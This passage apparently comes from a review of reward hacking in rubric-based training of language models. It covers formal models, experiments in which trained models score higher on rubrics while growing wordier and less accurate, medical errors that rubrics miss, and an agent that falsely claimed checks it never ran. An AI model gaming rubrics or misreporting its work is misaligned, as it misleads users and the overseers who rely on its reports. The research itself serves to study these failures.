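Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the argument to AI. Their agent divides a fixed amount of effort among qualities, with diminishing returns to each. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how far the reward, rather than what the designer wants, drives the agent's behaviour. Each quality has an effective weight of $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$, where $r$ is its weight in the reward and $w$ its true importance. For an unscored quality $r$ is zero, which leaves only $(1-\lambda)w$.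 Wang and Huang prove that every unscored quality then gets no more effort than it would in the ideal division, and usually less.

For example, suppose two qualities are equally important and each improves with the square root of effort, but only one is scored, at its true weight of 1. The ideal division of effort is 50–50. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the scored quality takes 80% of the effort and total quality is 5% below the best possible. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it takes 99% and total quality is 23% below the best possible.

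Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural result of any finite evaluation, but their theorem is narrower. It compares the trained agent with an ideal one, not with the agent before training, so an unscored quality could improve throughout training and still end up below the ideal. They also accept that an unscored quality can "free-ride" on a scored one, for example when more careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. This weakens the effect but doesn't remove it unless the two qualities are perfectly correlated.

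Scoring a quality may not be enough to protect it, because in Wang and Huang's model a quality still gets too little effort if its weight in the reward is too small. Consistent with this, *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that scores on conciseness criteria fell steadily during training while the total rubric reward rose.

A pay scheme for British family doctors provides a large real-world test of the economic theory. In 2004 the National Health Service tied 20–25% of general practices' income to more than 150 indicators of good care. *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme* (Ho, Mercer et al., 2025) reviewed the results. After one year, the paid indicators were a median of 6.1 percentage points above their earlier trend, but after three years the gain had shrunk to 0.7 points. For 19 indicators that were never tied to pay, the median change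 from trend was zero after one year and −1.9 points after three. That decline was larger (−4.3) among the nine that covered simple routines, such as taking a measurement, and close to zero (−0.2) among the ten that concerned treatments.

Neglect of the unpaid work did appear, but it was slow, small and uneven. The unpaid figures come from a single study and reflect what doctors recorded, which can differ from what they did. Most of a practice's income didn't depend on the indicators, and doctors have professional standards and patients who complain. These restrain neglect, whereas a policy in rubric training usually has no such restraint apart from the penalty for straying from the base model, so the doctors' experience probably understates the risk.

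### Optimising a subset of what matters

In the economic models, optimisation stops at a compromise between scored and unscored work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if it continues. In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better but uses up a shared resource, and no attribute can fall below its minimum.

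Their first theorem is that if the optimisation converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. This is because, if one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resource to increase a mentioned one, and get a higher score.

The model's example is a system that recommends content online. The designer values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. If the system raises those two evenly at the expense of the others, it passes through 5, 5, 5 and 5, the best possible state, with a total of 20. It then continues to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which totals 14.1 and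 is worse than the start. The score on revenue and engagement rises throughout.

A minimum of zero limits the damage here. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, pushing any attribute far enough must lead to a state that is impossible or bad, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall very low. The second condition is plausible for medical advice, since there is almost no limit to the harm a wrong dose can do.

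Other assumptions fit rubric training less well. In this model every attribute competes with every other, so an unscored quality can't improve as a side effect of improving a scored one. The machine also optimises without end, while rubric training usually stops after a few passes through the prompts. A short run might stop near the peak, but the theory gives no way to locate it from the score.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer who keeps revising the objective can do better. At each point the designer mentions the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and replaces the objective before the machine has moved far. True utility then rises at every step until the most valuable attributes are equally worth improving. The guarantee requires a designer who can tell which attributes matter most at the moment, and a machine that never sacrifices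 an unmentioned attribute without gaining anything in return. Without that last condition, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once.

### When earning points also causes harm

An unscored quality can get worse even when it does not compete with scored qualities for resources. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eat Your Precision* that the usual rubric score works like recall, the share of wanted items that a search finds. Each extra statement can therefore earn points, but it can also be wrong.

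A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose all the criteria are presence-based, and each statement in an answer has a 5% chance of meeting any given criterion and a 5% chance of being false, independently of the other statements. An answer with $n$ statements misses a given criterion with probability $0.95^n$, so its expected rubric score is $1 - 0.95^n$. It contains $0.05n$ false claims on average. The last two columns show the score after subtracting a penalty for each false claim.

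| Statements | Expected rubric score | Expected false claims | Score with penalty of 0.1 | Score with penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 64% | 1 | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| 24 | 71% | 1.2 | 0.59 | **0.35** |
| 45 | 90% | 2.25 | **0.68** | 0.23 |
| 60 | 95% | 3 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 99% | 5 | 0.49 | −0.51 |

Without a penalty, a longer answer always has a higher expected score. Each added statement raises the score by less, and the 61st adds only about 0.2 percentage points. But GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, which magnifies small differences, so the incentive to write longer answers may not fade as quickly as the gains do.

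With a penalty $c$ per false claim, the expected score is highest at a particular length. The $n$th statement helps with a criterion only if all the earlier ones missed it, so its expected gain is $0.05 \times 0.95^{n-1}$, and its expected penalty is $0.05c$. Adding it raises the expected score as long as $0.95^{n-1} > c$. The best length is 45 statements for a penalty of 0.1 and 24 for a penalty of 0.3. At a penalty of 1, the full rubric score, even the first statement gains nothing on average, so no answer has a higher expected score than a blank page.

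A penalty that misses some errors is weaker than its stated size. If a rubric deducts 0.3 for a false claim but its criteria cover only one in three, the average deduction is 0.1 per false claim, and the best length rises back to 45. Experts who write criteria against a few particular mistakes are usually in this position.

The model holds the policy's skill fixed, but training may improve it. If the policy learned what rubrics usually ask for, so that each statement met a given criterion 10% of the time, the best length under a penalty of 0.1 would drop to 29 statements. The score would rise to 95%, with about 1.5 false claims instead of 2.25. Experiments are needed to determine which of these effects is larger. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers grew longer and contained more incorrect claims as rubric scores rose, though they caution that this is a correlation.

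Assuming that all statements are alike probably makes long answers look better than they are. A sensible answer begins with what the model knows best and what matters most, so later statements are less likely to meet a criterion and more likely to be false. The best length is then shorter than the table suggests.

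## Do models trained on rubrics get worse at what the rubric leaves out?

In the experiment that tested this most directly, the trained model covered more of each question but became less accurate, less relevant and much more long-winded. Language models that judged the answers without seeing the rubric preferred the model as it was before training. Human experts, however, have mostly preferred rubric-trained models to their base models, in studies that used other kinds of rubric or kept answers short.

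### Judging the same answers with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data company, trained four copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using rubrics from RubricHub. They trained two copies on medical prompts and two on science prompts. The two copies in each subject had the same prompts and settings and differed only in their grader: one had a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and the other a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers chose these graders by checking candidates against a panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

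The researchers had the panel compare answers from the medical copy trained with the strong grader with the base model's answers, once with the rubric and once without. Without the rubric, each judge saw only the question and the two answers. It rated both answers from 1 to 7 on completeness, factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and safety, then gave each an overall score. The judges read every pair in both orders to cancel out any preference for the answer that comes first.

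In the fever example, suppose the base model wrote answer A and the trained model wrote answer B. If the panel applied the rubric carefully and found that A met more of it, the training grader must have made an error by crediting B with criteria it didn't meet. If the panel prefers B with the rubric and A without it, B really does meet more criteria, but the rubric ignores its faults or gives them little weight. The same models judge both times, so a difference in ability can't explain why the verdict changed. The comparison doesn't distinguish a missing criterion from one with too little weight, such as the dropped guidewire for which a surgical trainee lost one point in 21.

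### The verdict reverses

The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when it did not. It picked a winner in both conditions on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of these, it chose the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it. It did the reverse on only 8.

The ratings without the rubric show where the trained model lost. The last column gives the changes for the same two models on HealthBench questions, which the researchers used as a second test.

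| Quality (1 to 7) | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On the medical prompts, only completeness improved, which is the quality that a list of things to include measures most directly. Conciseness fell by half. Factual correctness fell from just under 5 to 4, a noticeable loss in a medical answer, since the judges' instructions defined a 5 as one or two incorrect claims and a 3 as three or four. All three judges scored the trained model lower overall, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points, so the result doesn't depend on one company's judge model.

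Several unscored qualities ended up below their starting point here, which is worse than Wang and Huang's theorem requires. The theorem implies only that an unscored quality will end up below its ideal level.

The model's performance on the rubric's criteria changed as one would expect from their weights. The share of presence-based criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Ryu and colleagues saw almost the same changes in their training run (up 15.0 points and down 3.2). Because absence-based criteria carry so little weight, their decline lowered the rubric score by about 0.2 points, while the gains on presence-based criteria added more than 13. The absence-based criteria aren't strictly omissions, since the rubric contained them, but the reward gave the model very little incentive to meet them.

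Two details in the breakdown by type of criterion are more worrying than the totals:

- Criteria that ask for a safety warning, such as advice to see a doctor, showed the largest gain of all. The model met 25.6% of them before training and 60.4% after. Yet the judges without the rubric rated the trained model's answers slightly *less* safe.
- Criteria that ask whether statements are true also showed a small gain, from 36.2% to 39.1%, while the judges' rating of factual correctness fell. The rubric's own checks on truth therefore gave no sign of the decline.

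The mismatch on safety most likely arises because a general warning satisfies most safety criteria and is easy to add to any answer. For truth, many of the criteria may cover only part of an answer, so mistakes elsewhere aren't penalized. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

### A better grader helps, but not enough

The same pattern appeared in all four runs and was stronger with the weak grader. These changes in overall rating without the rubric appear to come from GPT-5.4's ratings alone, which would explain why the figure is −0.95 here and −1.02 from the full panel.

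| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Science prompts | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The stronger grader removed more than half of the decline in medicine and about four fifths of it in science. The science model trained with the stronger grader came closest to matching its base model but still won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

A better grader protects qualities that the rubric doesn't mention, perhaps because a weak grader accepts vague statements as meeting a criterion and so rewards padding even more than the rubric's writers intended. If so, grader errors may also explain some of the remaining decline, because GPT-OSS-120B still makes them. The judges' reversal is therefore good evidence that the rubric misses something, but the 0.95-point drop doesn't isolate the harm done by the omissions.

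The reversal would also have been hard to notice from the project's own measurements. In the medical run with the strong grader, the training reward and the panel's reward on the same rubric both rose, and the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.32. With the weak grader there was at least a warning, because the HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain.

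Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a way to decide when to stop training that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers become when the prompt contains only the question. The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. This signal closely followed the panel's rubric-based reward in every run (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and it correctly identified when training with the weak grader had stopped helping. With the strong grader, the signal kept improving to the end of training, while the judges without the rubric preferred the base model. Because the signal uses the rubric as its standard, it can detect errors by the grader but not omissions from the rubric.

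### Reasons for caution

The judges without the rubric still had criteria. Their instructions named five qualities, told them to count false claims, and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Most doctors would agree with that, but it tilts the scoring against long lists, which the trained model tended to write. The five ratings also overlap, since one rambling paragraph can lower conciseness, relevance and the overall score at once.

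No human compared the two sets of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against medical and science experts on the narrower task of deciding whether an answer meets a given criterion, and the three models had macro-F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.81. These scores support the half of the experiment that uses the rubric, but they are little evidence of whether a doctor would share the panel's overall preference. The researchers acknowledge that their judges and graders may share blind spots.

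Each configuration was also trained only once. Because training involves a lot of chance, a repeat might have produced a larger or smaller decline. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) partly fills this gap. Across three runs with different random seeds, the rubric score rose while performance on held-out physician criteria fell.

Seven billion parameters is small by current standards. The researchers also trained versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters, but only with the weak grader, and they examined only grader errors. The share of undeserved credit grew by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes. They did not test whether larger models also drift on qualities outside the rubric, so the finding that size makes no difference applies only to grader errors.

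The link between presence-based criteria and longer answers with more false claims is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on the same prompts with rebalanced rubrics, which would show whether the lopsided weights cause the problem. They list this as a next step.

Finally, language models wrote the rubrics used in training. The HealthBench test partly addresses this because physicians wrote its rubrics, but those were used only to evaluate the finished model. The panel preferred the trained model on 487 of 718 untied prompts with the physicians' rubrics, and the base model on 407 without them, so the reversal appears again but is much milder. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. That can't account for the ratings in the table above, because those judges never saw the criteria and the model had never trained on them.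 The questions are a more likely cause. HealthBench consists of conversations, and the trained model's answers lengthened much less there than on the medical reasoning questions.

### When human experts are the judges

No published study has repeated the full comparison with human experts. In several studies, people compared a rubric-trained model with its base model and mostly preferred the rubric-trained one.

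Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write research plans. A language model extracted ten criteria for each research goal from a published paper. Twenty-five machine learning experts compared plans for 100 goals, three experts to a goal, and preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the annotations. They found its plans more thorough and better matched to the requirements, but chose its plan as more feasible only 36.4% of the time and as clearer to carry out 43.7% of the time.

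The trained model's decline in feasibility looks like the result of grader error, since feasibility was part of the reward. The grader had to check each criterion against seven general guidelines, one of which asked for plans that don't waste money or effort. The grader, a frozen copy of the base model, scored the plans as steadily improving on that guideline, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, scored them as getting worse. Without further tests, we can't tell from a user complaint whether the rubric or the grader is to blame.

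Goel and colleagues also took precautions that Mahmoud and colleagues didn't. They penalized plans longer than 750 words because plans had grown a lot in early trials. They stopped training at step 100 because, from about step 120, Claude's scores no longer rose along with the grader's. The experts' preference therefore shows that rubric training can improve a model when someone limits length and monitors training for problems, which doesn't contradict the Scale AI result.

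*CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues, 2026) is a closer match to that experiment because it uses medical questions, a rubric for each case and a model of similar size. The researchers, led by a team at ASUS, split hospital records at random points. For each record, a language model that could see what happened to the patient after the split wrote the question and the rubric, including criteria with negative points. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B against these rubrics, showing it only the earlier part of each record. In blind comparisons with the base model, two orthopaedic surgeons preferred the trained model 89.5% of the time, and two family doctors preferred it 62.7% of the time.

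Against GPT-5, the surgeons chose the trained model 85.6% of the time and the family doctors chose it 48.0% of the time. The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long as GPT-5's. The surgeons liked the longer answers, and one comment equated missing something with "medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and fewer tests, since hospitals don't have unlimited resources.

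So whether thoroughness is a virtue or a fault depends on the reader. The judges in the Scale AI experiment were instructed to treat padding as a fault. Readers who want exhaustive answers might forgive the trained model's poor conciseness, though presumably not its factual errors. Nagar and colleagues blended their trained model's parameters with those of the base model before testing it. Blending raised its score on their own test by 7 points and may have restored some general abilities that training had weakened, so the doctors' verdict reflects both rubric training and blending.

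The evidence from non-experts is weaker. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combined rubrics with automatic checks and an overall quality score, then compared a trained 7-billion-parameter model with its base on 150 prompts. By majority vote, human raters favored the trained model on 50.7% of prompts and the base model on 40.7%, a margin of 15 prompts that could be due to chance. Model judges favored the trained model on 63.3% and the base on 23.3%. They rated the trained model more favorably than people did, so we can't assume that model judges always exaggerate the damage.

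### Frontier models and expert-written rubrics

The strongest result in favor of rubric training comes from Google DeepMind. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) trained Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations in which another model played the patient and sometimes hid or downplayed symptoms. Board-certified clinicians compared the trained and base models on 97 cases without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model in 87.6% of cases and judged its treatment plans more appropriate in 75.3%. In tests with difficult patients, the trained model missed about a third fewer warning signs of serious illness.

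DeepMind graded every consultation on the same 26 scales, most of them running from 1 to 5, rather than on a rubric that experts had written for that one prompt. The grader could see the correct diagnosis. The scales covered things that per-prompt rubrics tend to leave out, such as whether the notes were accurate, well organized and succinct, and a consultation that ran too long lost points. Each of the most serious safety failures could lose up to 3 points, which was also the maximum for doing everything well, so one such failure could cancel the score of an otherwise perfect consultation. If the trouble in the Scale AI experiment came from rubrics that mostly reward additions, a reward like DeepMind's should do better. But the two experiments differ in too many other ways (model, task, grader and judges) to prove that this was the cause.

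Few researchers have trained on per-prompt rubrics written or checked by experts. The available results look mildly reassuring:

- Rezaei and colleagues trained a model on human-written rubrics and improved every benchmark result except one. The exception was the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test in which a model compares two answers, after a correction for the judge's liking for long ones. It fell from 28.2% to 26.9%.
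- *ClinAlign* (2026) describes training on rubrics that doctors had checked. Scores rose on HealthBench and also on Arena-Hard, a test of general usefulness that has no connection with the medical rubrics.

The drop on AlpacaEval is small, but it occurs on the only measure that is both independent of the rubrics and adjusted for length. ClinAlign's gain on Arena-Hard is evidence that rubric training can also improve what the rubric leaves out, though a model judges the responses there too.

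Other studies of reward hacking with rubrics mostly concern the grader's errors rather than what the rubric leaves out. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On the hardest HealthBench questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Both judges worked from rubrics, so the growing gap between their scores measures undeserved credit from GPT-4o-mini. The paper proposes ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, which stops the policy from relying on any one of them. This softened the decline, by up to 7 points on science questions, but it can't supply criteria that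 nobody wrote.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased their grader, for example by adding a bonus for answers that praise themselves, so this is again a test of grader error. One result still supports the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues, because a behavior that already went along with good scores spread sooner. In training on instruction-following tasks, the policy began to exploit a bonus for certain words after 116 steps and one for self-praise only after 478. Early in training, the favored words had appeared slightly more often in successful answers than in failed ones, while self-praise had appeared less often.

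The clearest account from a developer comes from the Chinese company Baichuan, which says in *Baichuan-M3* (2026) that rubric training made its previous medical model wordy and led it to use defensive stock phrases and invent details. It blames rubrics that were written from the question alone and stayed fixed while the model learned to exploit them. Baichuan gives no before-and-after measurements, but the faults closely resemble the ones that the judges marked down at Scale AI. No frontier laboratory has published the same test, with and without the rubric, for one of its own models, and nobody has run it on a model trained with a strong grader and expert-written rubrics.

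## How can an answer meet every criterion and still be false or harmful?

Even a grader that makes no mistakes can give full marks to a false or harmful answer. The criteria may not cover the falsehood, as with the made-up dose in answer B to the parent of the feverish baby. A false statement may also earn points if a criterion only requires the answer to mention a topic.

### One answer, step by step

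The grader checks answer B against one criterion at a time. It finds the three things the rubric asks for and returns "yes" for each. It then checks whether the answer recommends aspirin. The invented dose is for another medicine, so the grader returns "no" and the answer loses no points.

The grader reads the dose, and a capable model might well recognize that it is wrong, but the grader has nowhere to record the error. The grading instructions in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* require one true-or-false verdict per criterion and forbid explanations or extra fields. Mahmoud and colleagues have their graders explain each verdict, but each explanation still addresses only one criterion.

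Now suppose the advice about fluids was to give the baby bottles of plain water. Doctors warn against this in the first months of life because too much water can dilute the sodium in a baby's blood and cause seizures. The advice is still to keep the child hydrated, so a grader that applies the criterion as written awards the 3 points.

Grading rules can make it easier for a bad answer to meet a criterion. When a criterion lists examples after "such as" or "including", Mahmoud and colleagues instruct the grader to accept an answer that gives only one. If the criterion asks for ways to save electricity, such as LED bulbs or a lower thermostat setting, mentioning LED bulbs is enough. This rule is fair to answers that choose different examples, but it also lets a policy earn full credit for the criterion by naming one item.

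A false answer is much less likely to meet a criterion that states the correct fact than one that doesn't. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* with 195 medical questions, each paired with one correct answer and one false but plausible answer. Language models wrote about 29 criteria per question. Another model classified 79% of the criteria as factual, meaning that a reference book could settle them. The rest covered things like tone, structure or whether the answer "discusses" a topic. When at least one of the two answers met a factual criterion, the false answer failed it 69% of the time. The false answer failed the other criteria only 32% of the time, so it usually got the same credit as the correct one. Removing the factual criteria raised the share of pairs with tied scores from 3.6% to 39%.

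These conditions were favourable because the models that wrote the criteria could see the research summary that the correct answer came from. A rubric's author usually has no such summary, and sometimes gets the facts wrong. In *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics for financial research, three analysts reviewed expert rubrics for 45 questions. Three of the rubrics contained an error. In one, about Tesla, the sales figure for the fourth quarter of 2024 was apparently the third quarter's, so an answer had to give the wrong number to earn the point. One of the analysts did not comment on the errors in the other two rubrics, so there may be other errors that nobody noticed.

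### Planted errors that leave the score unchanged

Auditing ordinary answers would require specialists to find the errors first, so Farrow and colleagues planted errors instead. They had o3, an OpenAI model, answer questions from three medical benchmarks, then had a second model insert one error into each answer while changing as little else as possible. The errors came from a list of 13 types found in earlier studies of medical chatbots, and clinicians had helped revise the list. After automatic checks, the researchers scored both versions of each answer with the benchmark's own rubric and usual grader.

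Most of the errors made no difference to the score:

- On HealthBench, the two versions tied in 57.7% of 1,921 pairs.
- On LiveMedBench, which draws on real cases that patients posted online, they tied in 76.6% of 2,700 pairs.
- On HealthBench Professional, a newer set of questions from clinicians, they tied in 89.2% of 1,723 pairs. Its rubrics average only about two criteria per question, against eleven in the HealthBench sample.

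To check whether the errors mattered, twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) examined 117 of the HealthBench pairs, two to each pair. In 80.3% of the reviews, they judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. The table compares these judgements with the rubric scores for some of the HealthBench error types.

| Planted error | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher | Reviews saying the error could change care |
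|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a patient who needs care to wait | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 100% |
| Wrong treatment | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 94% |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 94% |
| Wrong diagnosis | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 78% |
| Wrong dose | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 100% |
| Invented evidence | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 50% |
| Wrong cut-off or target number | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 100% |
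| **All 13 types** | **31.1%** | **57.7%** | **11.2%** | **80%** |

The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong cut-offs could change a patient's care, yet the rubrics scored the original answer higher in fewer than 20% of these pairs. This is because rubric writers can foresee some errors more easily than others. A rubric about chest pain will probably require advice to see a doctor, so an answer that tells the patient to wait will fail a criterion. But a dose comes up only if the answer gives one, and the rubric writer doesn't know which medicines the answer will name.

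The version with the planted error scored higher in about one pair in nine. Some of this is probably noise, because the grader scored the two versions separately. Noise would also put the original ahead in some pairs, so the 31.1% probably overstates how often the rubrics caught the error. For wrong doses, Farrow and colleagues could not distinguish the rubrics' performance from chance on any of the three benchmarks.

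When the researchers regraded a set of HealthBench pairs with two other models, ties remained the most common result, so the grader isn't the main problem. Other scoring methods can also miss planted flaws. Farrow and colleagues cite an earlier study in which language models used as evaluators overlooked the loss of quality more than half the time.

The experiment measures what a rubric can detect, and its rates don't carry over directly to real answers. The errors were artificial, and the checks removed those that seemed unlikely to matter, so the sample consists mostly of serious ones. Nobody verified that the original answers were free of errors. A tie means that the error didn't lower the score, but the flawed answer seldom had a perfect score, since o3's answers earned 61% of the available points on average.

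Reviewers disagreed most about invented evidence, with reviewers of the same pair agreeing only 22% of the time. In one pair, the planted error was a fictional registry analysis of over 15,000 hair transplants, cited to support a correct success rate. A physiotherapist thought it would not change the patient's care. A doctor thought it could, because patients may be more willing to agree to a treatment that seems to have strong evidence behind it.

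### Invented evidence in research reports

Long research reports leave more room for invented evidence because readers can rarely check every source or method. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents on 100 research tasks, describes a report in which the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have cross-checked its results against a catalogue of 44 passages from two historical texts. The code it had run contained no such catalogue. The model also claimed to have used both texts in full, although the downloads had been cut off partway. An AI grader gave the report full marks on every dimension because it never compared the report with the code.

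That single case gives no rate, but *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open questions in biomedicine, provides one for citations. It includes an audit of 4,863 citations that AI agents made, in which only about 35 identifiers (0.7%) were invented. Over 99% of the identifiers from Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 existed, but only 84.7% of those from GLM-5.1, which tended to make up registration numbers for clinical trials.

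Citing the wrong real paper was far more common than citing one that doesn't exist. The audit found this error in 15.9% of all citations, or about 30% when averaged across models. A criterion such as "supports the claim with a citation" would accept both errors, and checking that the identifier exists would catch only the nonexistent papers. The figures don't take rubric scores into account, so they don't show whether high-scoring answers had fewer bad citations.

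Checks for invented identifiers can also be wrong. The first pass of the *OpenBioRQ* audit overstated the number of invented identifiers more than tenfold because it counted failed database requests as missing papers. A reward with the same fault would penalize citations of real papers.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) says that other benchmarks for research reports assess a report's quality and whether sources support its claims, but do not verify that the cited web addresses exist. It also summarizes results from DRACO, a set of 100 tasks from real use of the search service Perplexity. DRACO's rubrics cover citation quality and factual accuracy, the areas where AI agents did worst. The best system scored 65% on citations and 68% on accuracy. So rubrics can reveal such faults when they include criteria for them.

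### Which faults does the reward encourage?

Planted errors show what a rubric misses, but not which faults training on it would encourage. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a way to identify those faults before training. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, made one type of edit at a time, and recorded how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale.

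| Edit to the answer | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the rubric without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion only in part | +2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer, keeping its meaning | +1.1 |
| Add an unneeded high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

Paraphrasing an answer shouldn't change its reward, so any change is a rough measure of noise. Relative to that noise, adding a needless test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it, though the paper's remedy includes clauses that do. Deleting the most important advice barely lowered the reward, while naming an item raised it much more than either edit lowered it. If these effects add up, an answer that drops its most important advice and names one extra item gains about 6 points.

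Grading an answer before and after changing one feature reveals the incentive before training, because GRPO also compares answers to the same prompt. The difference in reward shows how strongly training would favor or discourage that feature. The test needs only the grader, while a single training run by Mahmoud and colleagues used 16 GPUs for about a day and a half.

The result can't fully predict which behaviours training will reinforce. An edit isolates the effect of the behaviour itself, while the covariance theorem of Shapira and colleagues concerns any association between a behaviour and high scores, whatever the reason. If answers with unneeded tests also tend to name more items from the rubric, training could make such tests more common even though the test alone earns nothing. Training also can't reinforce a rewarding behaviour until the policy produces it. The researchers chose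 edits that mirror what trained policies do, so they already knew which faults to look for, but someone using the method on a new kind of task would have to guess.

The rubric also doesn't account for the whole 7.3-point gain. Some of the criteria may have asked for an explanation, in which case the grader was wrong to accept answers that gave only a name. A stricter grader would then shrink the gain.

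The wording of the criteria also makes a large difference. Naming an item raised the reward by 2.4 points in general dialogue. The 1.3-point gain in writing was too small to distinguish from zero. In science, naming an item changed the reward by −0.8 points, and 195 of the 300 edits had no effect. The science criteria asked for steps such as deriving a threshold energy from a conserved quantity, which a model can't do just by mentioning the quantity.

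The medical policy trained on this reward behaved much as the edits suggest. Given only the words "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. Training had not used these criteria, one of which required that the advice to seek care not be buried in a long text. In another answer, the instruction to call 911 appeared only after more than 2,000 characters.

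### More claims, and more false ones

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their own training runs. They took the answers to 200 prompts at eight points during training and counted the factual claims and how many of them were incorrect. Both counts rose as training went on. The researchers then compared the counts with the criteria that each answer met.

Pooling answers to different prompts can hide an increase in false claims as rubric scores rise. Suppose that on an easy question, training raises the rubric score from 60% to 80% and the number of false claims from one to two. On a hard question, the score rises from 20% to 40% and the false claims from four to five. False claims increase with the score on each question, but among all four answers, the two with the highest scores have the fewest false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern, known as Simpson's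 paradox, in their data. To avoid it, they subtracted each prompt's average from its values, so that each answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt.

The table gives the resulting correlations. The HealthBench rows come from a repeat of the analysis on that benchmark, with 11 points during training.

| Share of criteria met | Total claims | Incorrect claims | Share of claims that are incorrect |
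|---|---|---|---|
| Presence-based, training rubrics | +0.44 | +0.20 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based, training rubrics | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| Presence-based, HealthBench | +0.17 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Absence-based, HealthBench | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

Answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, mainly because they made more claims overall. The share of claims that were false was about the same, much as in the simple model above, where every statement has a 5% chance of being false. This pattern held even for criteria that ask for safety warnings, where meeting the criteria had a correlation of +0.33 with total claims and +0.19 with incorrect ones. Answers that met more absence-based criteria had a slightly smaller share of false claims.

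This also helps explain why the judges who didn't see the rubric lowered their ratings for factual correctness. Their scale was based on the number of errors in an answer, so a model that makes more claims gets a lower rating even if each claim is as reliable as before.

The correlations are weak, however. A correlation of 0.20 means presence-based criteria account for only about 4% of the variation in false claims between answers to the same prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt also doesn't remove the effect of training time. Many features of the answers changed during training, and any two that rose together would be correlated even if neither caused the other. The share of absence-based criteria that the answers met hardly changed, which alone would keep the correlations for those criteria small.

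### Accuracy per claim and accuracy per answer

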